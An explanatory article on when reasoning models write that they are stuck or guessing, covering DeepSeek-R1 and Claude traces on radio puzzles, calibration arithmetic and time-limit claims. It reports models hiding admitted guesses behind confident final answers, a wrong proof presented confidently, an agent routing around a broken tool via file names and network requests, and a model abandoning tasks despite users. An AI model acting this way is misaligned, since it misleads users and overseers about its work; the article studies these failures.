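# When reasoning models say they are stuck or guessing, and whether it predicts wrong answers

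## Reasoning traces, final answers and calibration

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before giving the user a final answer. On hard problems, the model sometimes writes in the trace that it is stuck, short of time, giving up or guessing, but it usually still gives a final answer. These statements matter because they might predict a wrong answer, and a user who reads only the final answer may never see them.

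One word puzzle given to DeepSeek-R1, a model released in January 2025, asked for a five-letter, two-syllable word that becomes a three-syllable word when you replace its middle letter with the one before it in the alphabet. R1 tried CABIN, which gives the non-word CAAIN, then BREAD, and its trace ends with "No. I give up." Its final answer nevertheless offered "penne" and "penné" as the solution, with three numbered steps leading to it. One step changes an *n* to an *m*, though "penné" has no *m*. Wu, Lucchetti and colleagues (2025), who found the case while testing models on radio puzzles, point out in *PhD Knowledge Not Required* that this answer appears nowhere in the trace.

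### How a trace and a final answer come about

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and all the earlier text influences each new token. A reasoning model writes its trace and then its final answer in this way, with a marker between them. The trace therefore works as scratch paper, since the model can use an early result in every later step. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens for the length of a trace.

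An experiment in *The First Impression Problem* (2025) made R1 skip its reasoning trace by starting the model's reply with the words "The answer is:". The problem was to find the smallest number base in which more than ten two-digit numbers equal the square of the sum of their digits. Some algebra shows that the base minus one must have at least four different prime factors, so the answer is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 + 1, or 211. R1 consistently answered with numbers between 15 and 25.

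R1's traces have a fairly regular structure. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) divided 400 of them into stages. R1 restates the problem, works through it at length to an interim answer, reconsiders that answer in several shorter cycles that often open with "Wait" or "Alternatively", and then settles on a final answer. One example is a primary-school problem that asks how many bolts of fibre a robe takes if it needs 2 bolts of blue and half that much white. R1 gets 3 on its first pass, reconsiders the wording three times, and gets 3 again. Its reply sets out the sum in numbered steps and omits all the hesitation. This correct reply looks much like the wrong one in the penne case.

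Reinforcement learning accounts for a good deal of this. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes the procedure for R1-Zero, the model's precursor. For each training question the model writes 16 complete outputs. A program compares each final answer with the known solution and gives a reward for a correct one, and a reward of equal weight goes to outputs that put the working and the answer in their proper places. The score that drives learning is relative to the group:

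A = (reward of this output − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 outputs are correct and all 16 have the right format, each correct output scores about +1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. Training then makes the text of the correct outputs, including the working, more likely and the text of the others less likely. The working itself is not scored. An output that ends in an honest "I could not solve this" scores −0.6, the same as a wrong guess, which is one reason why training rewards guessing.

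During this training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a US math competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its outputs grew steadily longer, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent, although no reward specifically targeted it. DeepSeek also trained R1 on example traces in a conversational style, then added a helpfulness reward that judged only the final answer, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. A separate harmlessness reward did cover the trace. As a result, the pressure to please a reader has fallen mostly on the final answer rather than the trace.

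Marjanović and colleagues warn that R1's human-sounding patterns may owe much to its training examples, some of which human annotators had corrected, so R1 may not have discovered phrases such as "wait" or "I give up" for itself. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training creates behaviours such as checking and backtracking or teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has. In the paper's hybrids, the base model wrote the text, while signals from the reasoning model determined when to steer it towards one behaviour or another. The hybrid recovered about 76% of the performance gap between the base and reasoning models when the reasoning model had been trained by reinforcement learning, but 11% when it had learned by imitating another model's traces. Each figure comes from a single family of models, so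 something other than the training method may explain part of the difference. Still, the result suggests that an imitating model may copy its teacher's phrases along with its methods, possibly including phrases of doubt.

A trace does not necessarily include the computation behind the answer. Marjanović and colleagues found that R1 keeps re-examining steps it has just confirmed, and they concluded that its remarks about its own confidence do not faithfully track its progress. In the penne case, Wu and colleagues could not find the answer in the trace at all.

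### Admissions, hedges, backtracking, refusals and abstentions

An *admission* is a statement in the trace, such as "No. I give up", that the model is stuck, giving up, short of time or guessing. It is about the whole attempt, and if it is true, little reasoning supports the answer that follows.

A *hedge* is weaker than an admission. It is a word or phrase of doubt, such as "perhaps" or "I'm not sure", and it may apply to a single step or to nothing in particular. In R1's trace for the robe problem, the remark "I'm not super confident with these kinds of problems" comes just before a sum that comes to 3. Such hedges are partly a writing style, so counting them as admissions produces many false alarms.

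In *backtracking*, the model drops a step or a result and tries something else. This often comes with "wait", but it need not express doubt about the outcome or lead towards the right answer. In another trace that Marjanović and colleagues reproduce, R1 had to count the ways of seating eight people at a round table with three friends together. It found the correct answer, 720, then backtracked to 240, and much later arrived at 480.

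A *refusal* on safety grounds is part of the final answer. The model declines because the request is prohibited, whether or not it could do the task. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, some Claude models may refuse when a user asks them to reproduce their internal reasoning in the reply. The API puts these refusals in their own category, so researchers can separate them from failures on hard problems.

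An *abstention* is a final answer in which the model says it has no solution instead of guessing. A model can admit defeat in its reasoning trace without abstaining, as R1 did on the word puzzle, and another model might abstain after a trace that contains no admission. An empty reply is not an abstention. Developers can set a token budget, which limits how much text the model may produce, and OpenAI warns that a model can use up this budget on reasoning before it produces any visible text.

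### Calibration

Calibration is the match between how confident a model says it is and how often it is right. If a model says it is 80% sure of each of a hundred answers and about eighty are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. To measure calibration over a whole test, researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of correct answers.

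| Bin (stated confidence) | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 20 | 30% | 5 | 25% | 5 points |
| 50% to 75% | 30 | 60% | 12 | 40% | 20 points |
| Above 75% | 50 | 90% | 35 | 70% | 20 points |

The calibration error is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

calibration error = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

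Here that is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.5 × 20, or 17 percentage points. Confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, so this imaginary model is overconfident. An equally underconfident model would also score 17 points, because the formula uses only the size of each gap, not its direction. The result also depends somewhat on where the researcher sets the bin edges.

A more serious limitation is that a model can have a low calibration error without being able to pick out its own mistakes. The invented model got 52 of its 100 answers right. If it had given every answer a confidence of 52%, its calibration error would have been zero, but its confidence would have been the same for right and wrong answers.

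### Base rate, precision and recall

An admission does not come with a percentage, so a researcher can treat it as a yes-or-no flag on the answer and measure how well the flag picks out wrong answers. Suppose that 15 of the traces for the same hundred answers contain an admission. These counts are also invented.

| | Wrong answer | Right answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission in the trace | 12 | 3 | 15 |
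| No admission | 36 | 49 | 85 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

The *base rate* is the share of all answers that are wrong (here 48%). *Precision* is the share of flagged answers that are wrong (12 of 15, or 80%). *Recall* is the share of wrong answers that are flagged (12 of 48, or 25%).

In this example, a reader who sees an admission has good reason to distrust the answer, because the chance of an error rises from 48% to 80%. A reader who sees none learns very little, because 36 of the 85 answers without an admission are wrong, and that rate of 42% is only slightly better than the base rate. This is because admissions have high precision but low recall as a sign of error.

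Interpreting a flag's precision requires the base rate, which here is the share of questions the model gets wrong. On a test where a model gets 80% of the questions wrong, a flag with 80% precision carries no information, since answers picked at random would do as well. Precision also changes from one test to another even if the model's behavior stays the same. In the table, admissions occur in 25% of the traces with wrong answers and in about 6% of those with right answers. If those rates held on an easier test of 1,000 questions, of which the model got only 100 wrong, the flag would mark 25 wrong answers and about 52 right ones. Its precision would drop to roughly a third, while its recall would stay at 25%. Precision measured on a hard competition exam is therefore a poor guide to precision on everyday questions.

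### Which traces outsiders can read

All of these measurements require reading the traces, and in 2026 whether that is possible depends on who made the model. Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its parameters, and keep everything it writes. R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are both open-weight, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how hosts can pass on the full trace. DeepSeek also shows the trace to customers of its own service. According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, the interface to DeepSeek V4 returns the chain of thought in a separate field beside the answer.

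Companies with large closed models mostly offer summaries of the models' reasoning. OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning tokens of its hosted models, including GPT-5.5, but gives developers a summary on request. Google offers "thought summaries", which it describes as synthesized versions of the model's raw thoughts. On Anthropic's recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, the thinking field is empty unless the developer opts in to receive a summary written by a different model. No setting returns the original text, and Anthropic cites preventing misuse as a reason for withholding it.

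Summarized reasoning makes it harder to study admissions of being stuck or guessing. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning, but a summarizer could easily omit a phrase such as "I give up" or turn a blunt admission into a mild hedge. Counts of particular words in a summary would therefore partly measure the summarizer's word choices. For this reason, researchers who want to count these words have worked mainly with open-weight models and the few closed models that showed their full reasoning. One of these was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, whose full thinking output Anthropic continued to return after the Claude 4 models had switched to summaries.

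## How models say they are stuck or guessing

Wu and colleagues, who found the penne case, counted how often R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet said they were stuck or guessing. They tested both models on 594 puzzles from the Sunday Puzzle, a weekly challenge on the US radio network NPR that gives listeners several days to answer. Most of the puzzles involve wordplay and need only general knowledge, so a reader can easily see when an answer is wrong. Each model received only the puzzle text, and its reply counted as correct if it contained every phrase of the official answer.

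OpenAI's o1 did best, with 61% correct, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode got 45% and R1 got 36%. Writing a trace helped. Without one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 18%, and DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek built R1 from, got 11%. R1's output included "I give up" on 142 of the puzzles, and Claude's did on 18.

Models admit to being stuck or guessing in several overlapping ways. A model may give up and then give an answer it has not derived, settle for an answer it has already found to break a condition, claim that the problem is impossible or needs a computer, or guess at the end of a long search.

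### The penne and queueing traces

The penne trace is an example of an answer that appears without supporting reasoning. R1 introduces CABIN with the words "After much frustration, I'll guess the answer is", then drops it because the word it changes into is not real. Its next attempt turns BREAD into BRAID, which no longer follows the puzzle's rule because it changes two letters, neither of them to the preceding letter of the alphabet. R1 rejects this pair because it counts two syllables in each word, although each has only one, and then gives up.

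The trace therefore contains two admissions, "I'll guess" and "I give up", but the model's final answer is different from its guess in the trace. The final answer gives the pronunciations PEN-neh and pen-NAY and counts three syllables in the second word, though pen-NAY has two. The model then claims that the transformation fits the criteria, and doesn't mention frustration, guessing or giving up anywhere in the final answer.

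In the queueing trace, the puzzle asks for an eight-letter, three-syllable word that has the letter I in each syllable but no "I" sound, long or short. The official answer is "daiquiri". Near the end of the trace, R1 almost abstains, writing, "I think I have to give up and say I don't know". It continues, "but since I need to provide an answer", although the prompt contained only the puzzle and did not forbid saying "I don't know". R1 then picks "stirrup", even though it notes that the word has two syllables, and overlooks that it has only seven letters and a single I. It offers "queueing" as an alternative but calls it "a stretch", and ends with "But I'm really not certain."

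R1's final answer presents "queueing" as fitting the criteria, but the breakdown that follows contradicts this. The breakdown splits the word into "queu", "e" and "ing", so two of the three supposed syllables contain no I, and it describes the I in "ing" as short, which the puzzle rules out. The final answer then calls "queueing" a stretch and suggests that the puzzle's author probably meant "abseiling", which has nine letters, before repeating "queueing" as the answer. Some of the doubt in this trace does reach the user, though the words "give up" and "I don't know" do not.

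Listeners could solve both puzzles. According to the show's transcripts, 370 people sent in the right answer to the puzzle that R1 answered with "penne", and 500 sent in "daiquiri" for the other.

Wu and colleagues describe R1 as giving answers that it knows are wrong. The queueing trace partly supports this, since R1 states an objection to the word before choosing it. The penne trace doesn't support it, because the word never appears there and nothing in it shows that R1 had checked the word.

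A separate experiment does show that R1 is good at recognizing right answers. Wu and colleagues took 242 puzzles that R1 had answered both correctly and incorrectly, showed it one response of each kind, and asked it to choose. R1 picked the correct one 90% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 did so 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On another 69 puzzles, which o1 had solved and R1 never had, R1 chose the correct answer about 96% of the time. Choosing between two answers is easier than judging one alone, since one option may fail an obvious condition, so R1 might still accept "penne" if it had nothing to compare it with. But the results suggest that R1 often gives up because it hasn't found the right answer, and that it would have recognized the answer if it had.

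### Claims that a puzzle is impossible or needs a computer

Some admissions are about the problem rather than the model's own attempt. One puzzle asked for a famous person with a three-part name, such that the first and last letters of each part spell a European city and lake. The answer is the journalist Lulu Garcia-Navarro, whose name gives Lugano. Both R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept coming back to Lugano, but R1 concluded that a person with a suitable name was "Not likely" to exist, and Claude gave up, writing "The search space is quite large." None of the models Wu and colleagues tested solved the puzzle.

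Another puzzle asked for a double word square, a six-by-six grid in which every row and column spells a word. The twelve words had to include PONIES, ACCEPT, SEARED and CAVIAR. In 8 of 10 responses from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and 6 of 10 from R1, the output included a statement that the model could not solve the puzzle in a reasonable time and that the task needed computational tools. The output from o1 included a claim that no such square exists and a suggestion that the reader confirm this with word-square software. One does exist, with the rows ACROSS, CLARET, CAVIAR, EMIGRE, PONIES and TRENDS and the columns ACCEPT, CLAMOR, RAVINE, ORIGIN, SEARED and STRESS.

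A model can reasonably say that a puzzle needs a computer. A 1995 Sunday Puzzle asked for the two dictionary words with the most letters and no repetition, and only four listeners solved it, all by writing programs. A model that says a puzzle needs a computer and offers no grid is abstaining, and the user has a fair idea of why it stopped. Claiming that no solution exists also leaves the user without a grid, but it is much riskier because it presents the model's failure to find a solution as a fact about the puzzle, and in this case a solution did exist.

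### Traces that never conclude

A model can also fail without saying it is stuck or guessing, because it never stops reasoning. On 50 of the puzzles, R1 reached its limit of 32,768 output tokens before it wrote the marker that closes the trace, so it gave no final answer. Two puzzles had the most unfinished runs, with 5 out of 10 each. One asked for a well-known US city whose name and state together have 13 letters with no repeats, such as Casper, Wyoming. The other asked for a seven-letter food that turns into two synonyms when its first letter moves to fifth place (BRISKET gives RISK and BET).

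Wu and colleagues reran these two puzzles with R1's maximum window of 128,000 tokens, roughly four times the earlier limit, and 2 of the 10 runs for each puzzle still did not finish. Ten runs are few, but the limit seems to explain only some of the failures. Tests count both an unfinished trace and a wrong guess as errors, but a user can easily see that an answer is missing and can't easily tell that "penne", presented with three numbered steps, was a guess.

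There is some evidence that models get stuck in long traces, whether or not they say so. Wu and colleagues extracted the candidate answers from the traces of R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and found that, beyond a certain length, the models stopped producing new candidates and repeated old ones. Gemini's accuracy levelled off at about 10,000 tokens and R1's somewhat later, but well before 20,000. A model that says it is stuck late in a long trace may therefore be describing its search accurately. But the study did not compare traces with and without such remarks, so it cannot confirm this.

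Retracting an answer, even repeatedly, is backtracking. It becomes an admission of being stuck or guessing only if the model also says something about the attempt as a whole. One puzzle asked for a famous American whose first and last names have eight letters in all, with four instances of one consonant and no other consonant. R1 proposed Jesse Jackson, Woodrow Wilson, Eliot Ness and many others, and took back its answers 58 times. Wu and colleagues estimate that retractions of this kind occurred in 29 responses from R1, 18 from Gemini and 3 from o1-mini. The o1-mini cases presumably come from visible replies, since OpenAI hides that model's traces.

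A long response is a poor sign that a model is stuck, because the model may keep going after it has found the answer. In 10 responses, R1 found the right answer, then considered wrong alternatives before returning to it. One of these puzzles asked for a well-known category of exactly seven things. R1 reached "continents" early, then used three times as many tokens as it had taken to get there before giving it as the answer. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) reports a similar case in which a model derived the correct answer within 500 tokens and then wrote another 452. Sometimes the model never returns to the right answer. *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (2025), a study of Japanese riddles, counts wrong answers whose traces contain the correct one.

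### What the radio-puzzle counts measure

R1 wrote "I give up" on 142 of the 594 puzzles (24%), and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so on 18 (3%). R1 failed to finish on 8% of the puzzles. These are counts per puzzle, and the rate per trace could be much lower. Wu and colleagues ran R1 ten times on every puzzle for at least part of the study, which makes 5,940 traces. If the count of 142 includes every puzzle on which the phrase appeared in at least one of ten runs, then between 142 and 1,420 traces contained it, or 2.4% to 24% of the total. They do not report how many runs the count for either model covers, so part of the eightfold difference between the models could come from a difference in the number of runs.

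A search for the exact phrase "I give up" would miss R1's "I have to give up" in the queueing trace. It would also miss "I'll guess" and "The search space is quite large." The count probably understates how common admissions of all kinds are.

Wu and colleagues do not report how often the traces that gave up ended in wrong answers, so we can't compare them with R1's overall error rate of 64%. Their two worked examples both end in wrong answers, but they chose these to illustrate the failure. The results also may not carry over to other tasks. Verbal puzzles require a search through a huge number of words or names, and checking a candidate usually takes a few seconds. In a long proof, a model may make a mistake and have no similarly quick way to detect it.

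### Last-minute guesses on factual questions

A model that has searched for a long time without success may pick an answer at the end. *BARREL* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) calls this last-minute guessing and compares it to a student filling in an answer just before an exam ends. One of its examples comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained to imitate R1's reasoning traces. Asked what colour the liqueur Parfait d'Amour is, the model goes through golden, yellowish and amber, writes "I'm still not sure", and then writes "I'm going to go with that, but I'm not 100% sure." It adds that it might have to look this up later. Its final answer is "golden", which is wrong. The prompt had included examples of declining to answer.

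The paper's second pattern is *second-thought spiraling*, in which the model reaches the right answer and then reasons its way to a wrong one. Yang and colleagues sorted 50 wrong answers from each of three small models by hand to see how common the two patterns are.

| Model (50 wrong answers each) | Guessed at the last minute | Spiraled away from the right answer | Confirmed a false assumption | Changed the question |
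|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 29 | 14 | 6 | 1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 25 | 16 | 8 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24 | 19 | 7 | 0 |

In the last two groups, the model either wrongly confirms a false assumption it made early on or changes its reading of the question along the way. Last-minute guessing accounts for 78 of the 150 wrong answers, or 52%. Yang and colleagues do not say which question set these answers came from, but their main tests use factual questions from TriviaQA (general knowledge), SciQ (science) and NQ-Open (web searches).

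The 52% is the share of wrong answers classed as last-minute guesses, not the recall of admissions. A trace counts as a last-minute guess when an inconclusive search ends in a sudden commitment, even if the model never writes "guess" or anything like it. Some last-minute guesses must turn out right, especially on questions with few plausible answers, but the study sorted only wrong answers and so doesn't indicate how many.

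Confidence at the end of a trace doesn't guarantee a better answer either. Asked who composed the opera *Turandot*, the same Llama model named Puccini, the correct answer, but rejected him. It then wrote that it was "a bit confused" and later that it was "pretty confident" in Sergei Prokofiev. The remark about confusion was the only admission in the trace, and the model had withdrawn it by the end.

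Yang and colleagues trained a Llama model by ranking "I don't know" below a right answer but above a wrong one. The model scored about 61.5% on reliability, a measure that gives credit for declining to answer, compared with 39.3% for a version trained on R1's traces.

### Admissions in newer models and in mathematics

The radio puzzles and the factual questions both involve models that appeared in 2025 or earlier. Comparable counts for mathematics are hard to find, partly because researchers' categories don't include admissions. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) used GPT-5 to sort wrong answers to mathematics problems into four classes: overthinking (the model reaches the right answer but does not commit to it), logical errors, arithmetic errors, and a class for formatting problems, hallucinations and everything else. A solution that ends in "I'll just guess"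 would have to go into one of these classes, probably logical errors or the last one, and the results would not show the admission.

Schemes that classify single sentences come closer to capturing when a model says it is stuck or guessing. Venhoff and colleagues have a category for expressions of uncertainty such as "I'm not sure", defined as doubt that does not commit to an assumption or set out a next step. "I'll guess the answer is" expresses doubt but also commits to an answer, so an admitted guess like this has no clear place in their scheme.

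For the large closed models of 2026, the best descriptions come from developers, who can read the full traces. They publish some of their findings in system cards, which describe a model's tests and known behaviour. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a pattern in training that the company calls "answer thrashing", in which the model wavers between two answers. In the example, the model has to find the area S of a triangle and reaches the equation −½S = −12, which gives S = 24. It correctly works out 24 more than once but keeps writing 48. It writes "I keep writing 48 by accident" and later "Let me just accept that the answer is 48 and move on", and gives 48 as its final answer.

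The cause appears to be an error in the training data. The answer key for this problem gave 48, so training had rewarded the wrong number. Anthropic traced the model's answer to an internal feature that promotes "48" and was already active while the model read the problem. As in the queueing trace, the model objects to an answer and then gives it, but Opus 4.6 had already worked out the right answer, while R1 had found no better word. A faulty key can also distort measurements of admissions. A program that scored this answer against the key would mark 48 as correct and treat the model's objections as a false alarm.

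Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, estimates that answer thrashing occurs in about 0.01% of training transcripts, roughly 70% less often than with Opus 4.6. Wrong answer keys cannot be the only cause, because thrashing also happens with things such as variable names in code. The model usually recovers and gives the right output, but occasionally it gives up and returns a null answer, such as an empty list. This avoids a false answer, but the user does not learn what went wrong, as they would from an abstention.

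The same card contains the closest mathematical match to the radio puzzles. The task was to prove an algebraic inequality that has no proof as stated. Mythos Preview noticed early on that the problem left something unspecified, but tried to prove it anyway. It claimed to give up but carried on, and wrote "ugh" and "I'm stuck" several times. Eventually it settled on a trivial version in which the free variables equal zero, and went over this approach 56 times. It then confidently presented a wrong proof. Mythos Preview would have been right to call the problem unsolvable, and had already noticed why, whereas o1 was wrong to call the word square impossible.

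Anthropic also tracked patterns in the model's internal activity that correspond to emotion words. The pattern for "desperate" rose during the failed attempts at the inequality and dropped when the model settled on the trivial version. The patterns for "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as it presented the incorrect proof. In this one transcript, checking only the internal patterns at the end would have given no more warning of the error than reading the final answer.

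A second transcript ended differently. Mythos Preview had a simple question to answer, but the command-line tool it needed returned no output. The model made 847 attempts, including some that tried to extract the output through file names and network requests, and one of its code comments reads "This is getting desperate". It then drafted and redrafted an apology for being unable to answer. Admitting this may have been easier because the model had no output to present as a result.

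Neither card reports how often the models write that they are stuck or guessing. The closest figure is for "apparent affect", meaning language that would suggest an emotion if a person used it. An automated classifier found negative affect in 3.6% of Mythos Preview's training environments, mostly after repeated failures or when the reasoning went in circles. Like the radio-puzzle counts, this is not a rate per trace, because it is a share of task environments. It also doesn't measure guessing or wrong answers, since a calm "I'll guess" would not register as negative and a frustrated model may still find the right answer. In one example, Opus 4.6 works on an integral until its equation reduces to I = I, then writes "ANOTHER TAUTOLOGY!!" An internal feature for frustration was active at that point, but the remark is about one failed step, and the model calls the result "amazing" in the next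 lines.

Anthropic's affect monitoring also missed some cases in which Mythos Preview openly gave up. Several people at Anthropic reported that the model had abandoned a task because it was too difficult, said it did not wish to continue, and held to this even after several further exchanges with the user. Staff reported such cases often enough for the company to suspect that they were more than isolated incidents.

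## Claims about time pressure and effort

Models sometimes cite a lack of time when they say they are stuck or guessing. A model may write "given the time I've spent" before it settles for an answer, or remark that it is "time limited". A developer could respond by raising the limit, but that might produce a better answer only if the claim is true.

When a model writes "given the time I've spent", it is referring to past effort, which the trace partly records. "Time limited" refers to an outside constraint, and the model has information about that only if someone has supplied it.

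### What a model can know about its own effort

While it writes, a model has the prompt, the results of any tools it has called, and the text it has produced so far. From these it can roughly estimate how long the trace is and how many approaches it has tried, but it has no clock to measure elapsed time. The same 20,000-token trace takes 400 seconds on hardware that produces 50 tokens a second and 100 seconds on hardware that produces 200.

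Tools weaken the link between text and time further. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, write the total time for a task as a sum over its steps:

total time = Σ (time to generate the text of a step + time the tool takes in that step)

A short trace that waits for a slow tool can therefore take longer than a long trace that uses no tools.

A model also has no access to its token budget unless the prompt or a tool supplies the number. The radio-puzzle prompts, for example, did not include the limit that cut off some of R1's traces.

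### How to check a claim about time

| Situation | How to check the claim |
|---|---|
| The prompt or a tool tells the model about a real limit | Compare the claim with the limit and with how much the model had used when it wrote the claim |
| A real limit exists, but nobody tells the model | Look up the limit in the host's settings and see how close the trace came to it |
| No limit applies | Confirm this with whoever ran the model |

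Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once, so "no limit" here means no limit that the attempt could plausibly reach. The stated reason is plainly false only in that case. When a real limit exists, the model may misjudge how close it is, or may be right by luck about a limit that nobody mentioned.

No published study appears to have collected these statements and compared each one with the actual limit. A simple study could give a model the same problems with a stated limit of 8,000 tokens, with the same limit unstated, and with no effective limit. If the model mentioned time equally often in all three conditions, nothing about the limit could be inferred from its remarks.

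### Whether a false claim is a lie

Lying is usually defined as asserting something you believe is false with the intent to deceive someone. A model that writes "time limited" when no limit applies has written something false, but it may have no belief about whether there is a limit. R1's training also did little to reward traces for pleasing a reader, so the model had little reason to deceive one there. An excuse about time in the final answer would be more suspicious, but to show that it was a lie, a researcher would need evidence that the model had represented the absence of a limit and contradicted it anyway.

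The wording more likely comes from human writing. People who sit exams or work to deadlines often say they are out of time, and people had edited some of the traces DeepSeek used to train R1. Training may also teach a model to finish within a certain length. Ma and colleagues, for instance, capped generation at 16,384 tokens during reinforcement learning. If outputs that hit such a cap get no reward, a model could learn to finish early without being told the limit, and might keep doing so after release, when the cap no longer applies.

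The phrase could also be a loose way of saying that the search is no longer productive. This fits the radio puzzles, where long traces eventually stopped yielding new candidate answers. The phrase could still come from human writing, which would explain its wording, while a stalled search would explain when it appears.

Some evidence suggests that models carry a usable signal about when to stop. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* tested a seven-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 on 100 mathematics problems. The researchers extended several traces at once, instead of sampling one, and kept those to which the model gave the highest average probability. Accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, and the average trace shrank from 3,126 to 2,213 tokens. In the traces they kept, the marker that closes the trace tended to be the model's top choice when it appeared. This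 signal concerns reasoning that is ready to end in an answer, and the result doesn't establish whether a similar signal accompanies a search that has failed.

### Predicting how much reasoning is left

A model's remarks about time would have some basis if it could estimate how much of its reasoning it had completed. Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Predicting thinking time in Reasoning models*, defined progress as the share of a reasoning trace's total tokens written so far. They cut traces off at random points, gave Qwen3 models five worked examples, and asked them to estimate the progress of each partial trace. Qwen3-14B's average error was 24% larger than the error from always guessing the mean, and Qwen3-32B's was 59% larger.

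The same researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on DeepScaleR, a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters. The probes sorted each point of a trace into one of ten progress bands. They were correct 44% to 47% of the time, compared with roughly 10% by chance, and were off by a little under one band on average. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues conclude that the model's internal states encode its progress.

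Part of this success may come from position in the trace alone. A more elaborate probe learned to count tokens until the team changed the training data to prevent this. All the probes were trained on traces under 16,000 tokens, and on longer ones, where a model is most likely to be stuck, the simple probes' accuracy fell to about 16%. The prompted models were also different from the probed model, so the results do not show that a single model has information about its progress that it does not state.

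### Giving models a clock or a cutoff

Ma and colleagues gave models a real time limit and a tool that reported the elapsed time. They measured how long each model normally took, then allowed it three quarters of that time and counted any late answer as wrong. The table shows the percentage of runs that finished on time and the percentage in which the model called the tool at least once. AIME is the harder of the two mathematics tests.

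| Model | AIME: on time | AIME: used timer | MATH: on time | MATH: used timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.3 | 100 | 75 | 100 |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.3 | 40 | 34 | 8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.0 | 53.3 | 48 | 66 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.0 | 10 | 38 | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33.3 | 26.7 | 46 | 26 |
| TimelyLM-8B | 53.3 | 100 | 56 | 100 |

GPT-5.1 checked the timer in only 8% of its MATH runs, so any remark about the time remaining in the other 92% would have been a guess. On AIME, the harder test, DeepSeek-V3.2 checked the timer in every run but still finished late in two thirds of them. Because run times vary, some runs would have finished on time without any adjustment, so the on-time rates probably overstate how well the models managed their time.

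Ma and colleagues trained TimelyLM-8B to manage its time. The reward was zero for a late answer, a small fixed amount for a wrong answer on time, and more for a right answer on time, with a bonus for using most of the allotted time. Training made the model finish on time more often, but it still ran over on nearly half of the AIME problems. Because a wrong answer on time earns more than a late answer, the scheme also rewards guessing as the deadline approaches.

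*An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 open models under an externally imposed cutoff, using the primary-school word problems in GSM8K and the harder MATH500. The prompt warned that the reasoning might be interrupted. At 25 tokens before the limit, the software added "Time's Up! Therefore, the final answer is:" to the model's text, and the model completed the sentence. This consistently gave better results than cutting the text off at the limit.

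The next table gives the GSM8K accuracy of three reasoning models. The first three columns of figures show accuracy with prompts for step-by-step reasoning, and the last shows accuracy with a prompt to answer quickly and then check the answer.

| Model | 75 tokens | 175 tokens | 4,096 tokens | 175 tokens, answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 (32B) | 38.4% | 58.5% | 96.4% | 83.7% |
| QwQ (32B) | 36.2% | 45.7% | 95.5% | 60.9% |
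| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32.6% | 72.3% | 94.5% | 76.7% |

A real shortage of tokens clearly lowers accuracy, but these models were often right even at 175 tokens. A truthful remark about running out of room can therefore accompany a correct answer, particularly on easy questions. Searching traces for remarks about time can also mislead, because "Time's Up!" appears in the model's output although Sun and colleagues wrote it. The study measures how well models answer under a cutoff, not whether they can tell that one is coming.

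### The FrontierMath Erdős budget tool

A tool that reports the budget can be wrong. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 conjectures from the collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open as of August 2026. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of a proof. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours and a tool that reported how much of each remained. An attempt continued until the model resolved the conjecture or reached either limit, so writing "I give up" would not have ended it.

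One of the models was a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had not yet published its prices, so the software calculated its spending at the prices of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's prices turned out to be about twice as high. When the model had actually spent $300, the tool showed about $160 spent and $140 left, and the model paced its work by those figures. Attempts that reached $300 by the tool's count actually cost between $545 and $572.

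Astra resolved two conjectures within the intended budget, one for $218 and the other for $247. Another Astra attempt disproved a conjecture from 1931 about sets of numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. It succeeded before the meter reached the $300 limit, but its true cost was $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom excluded it as over budget. The official result counts it among the 66 remaining attempts that ran to the limit without a verified submission. The other four models resolved no conjectures.

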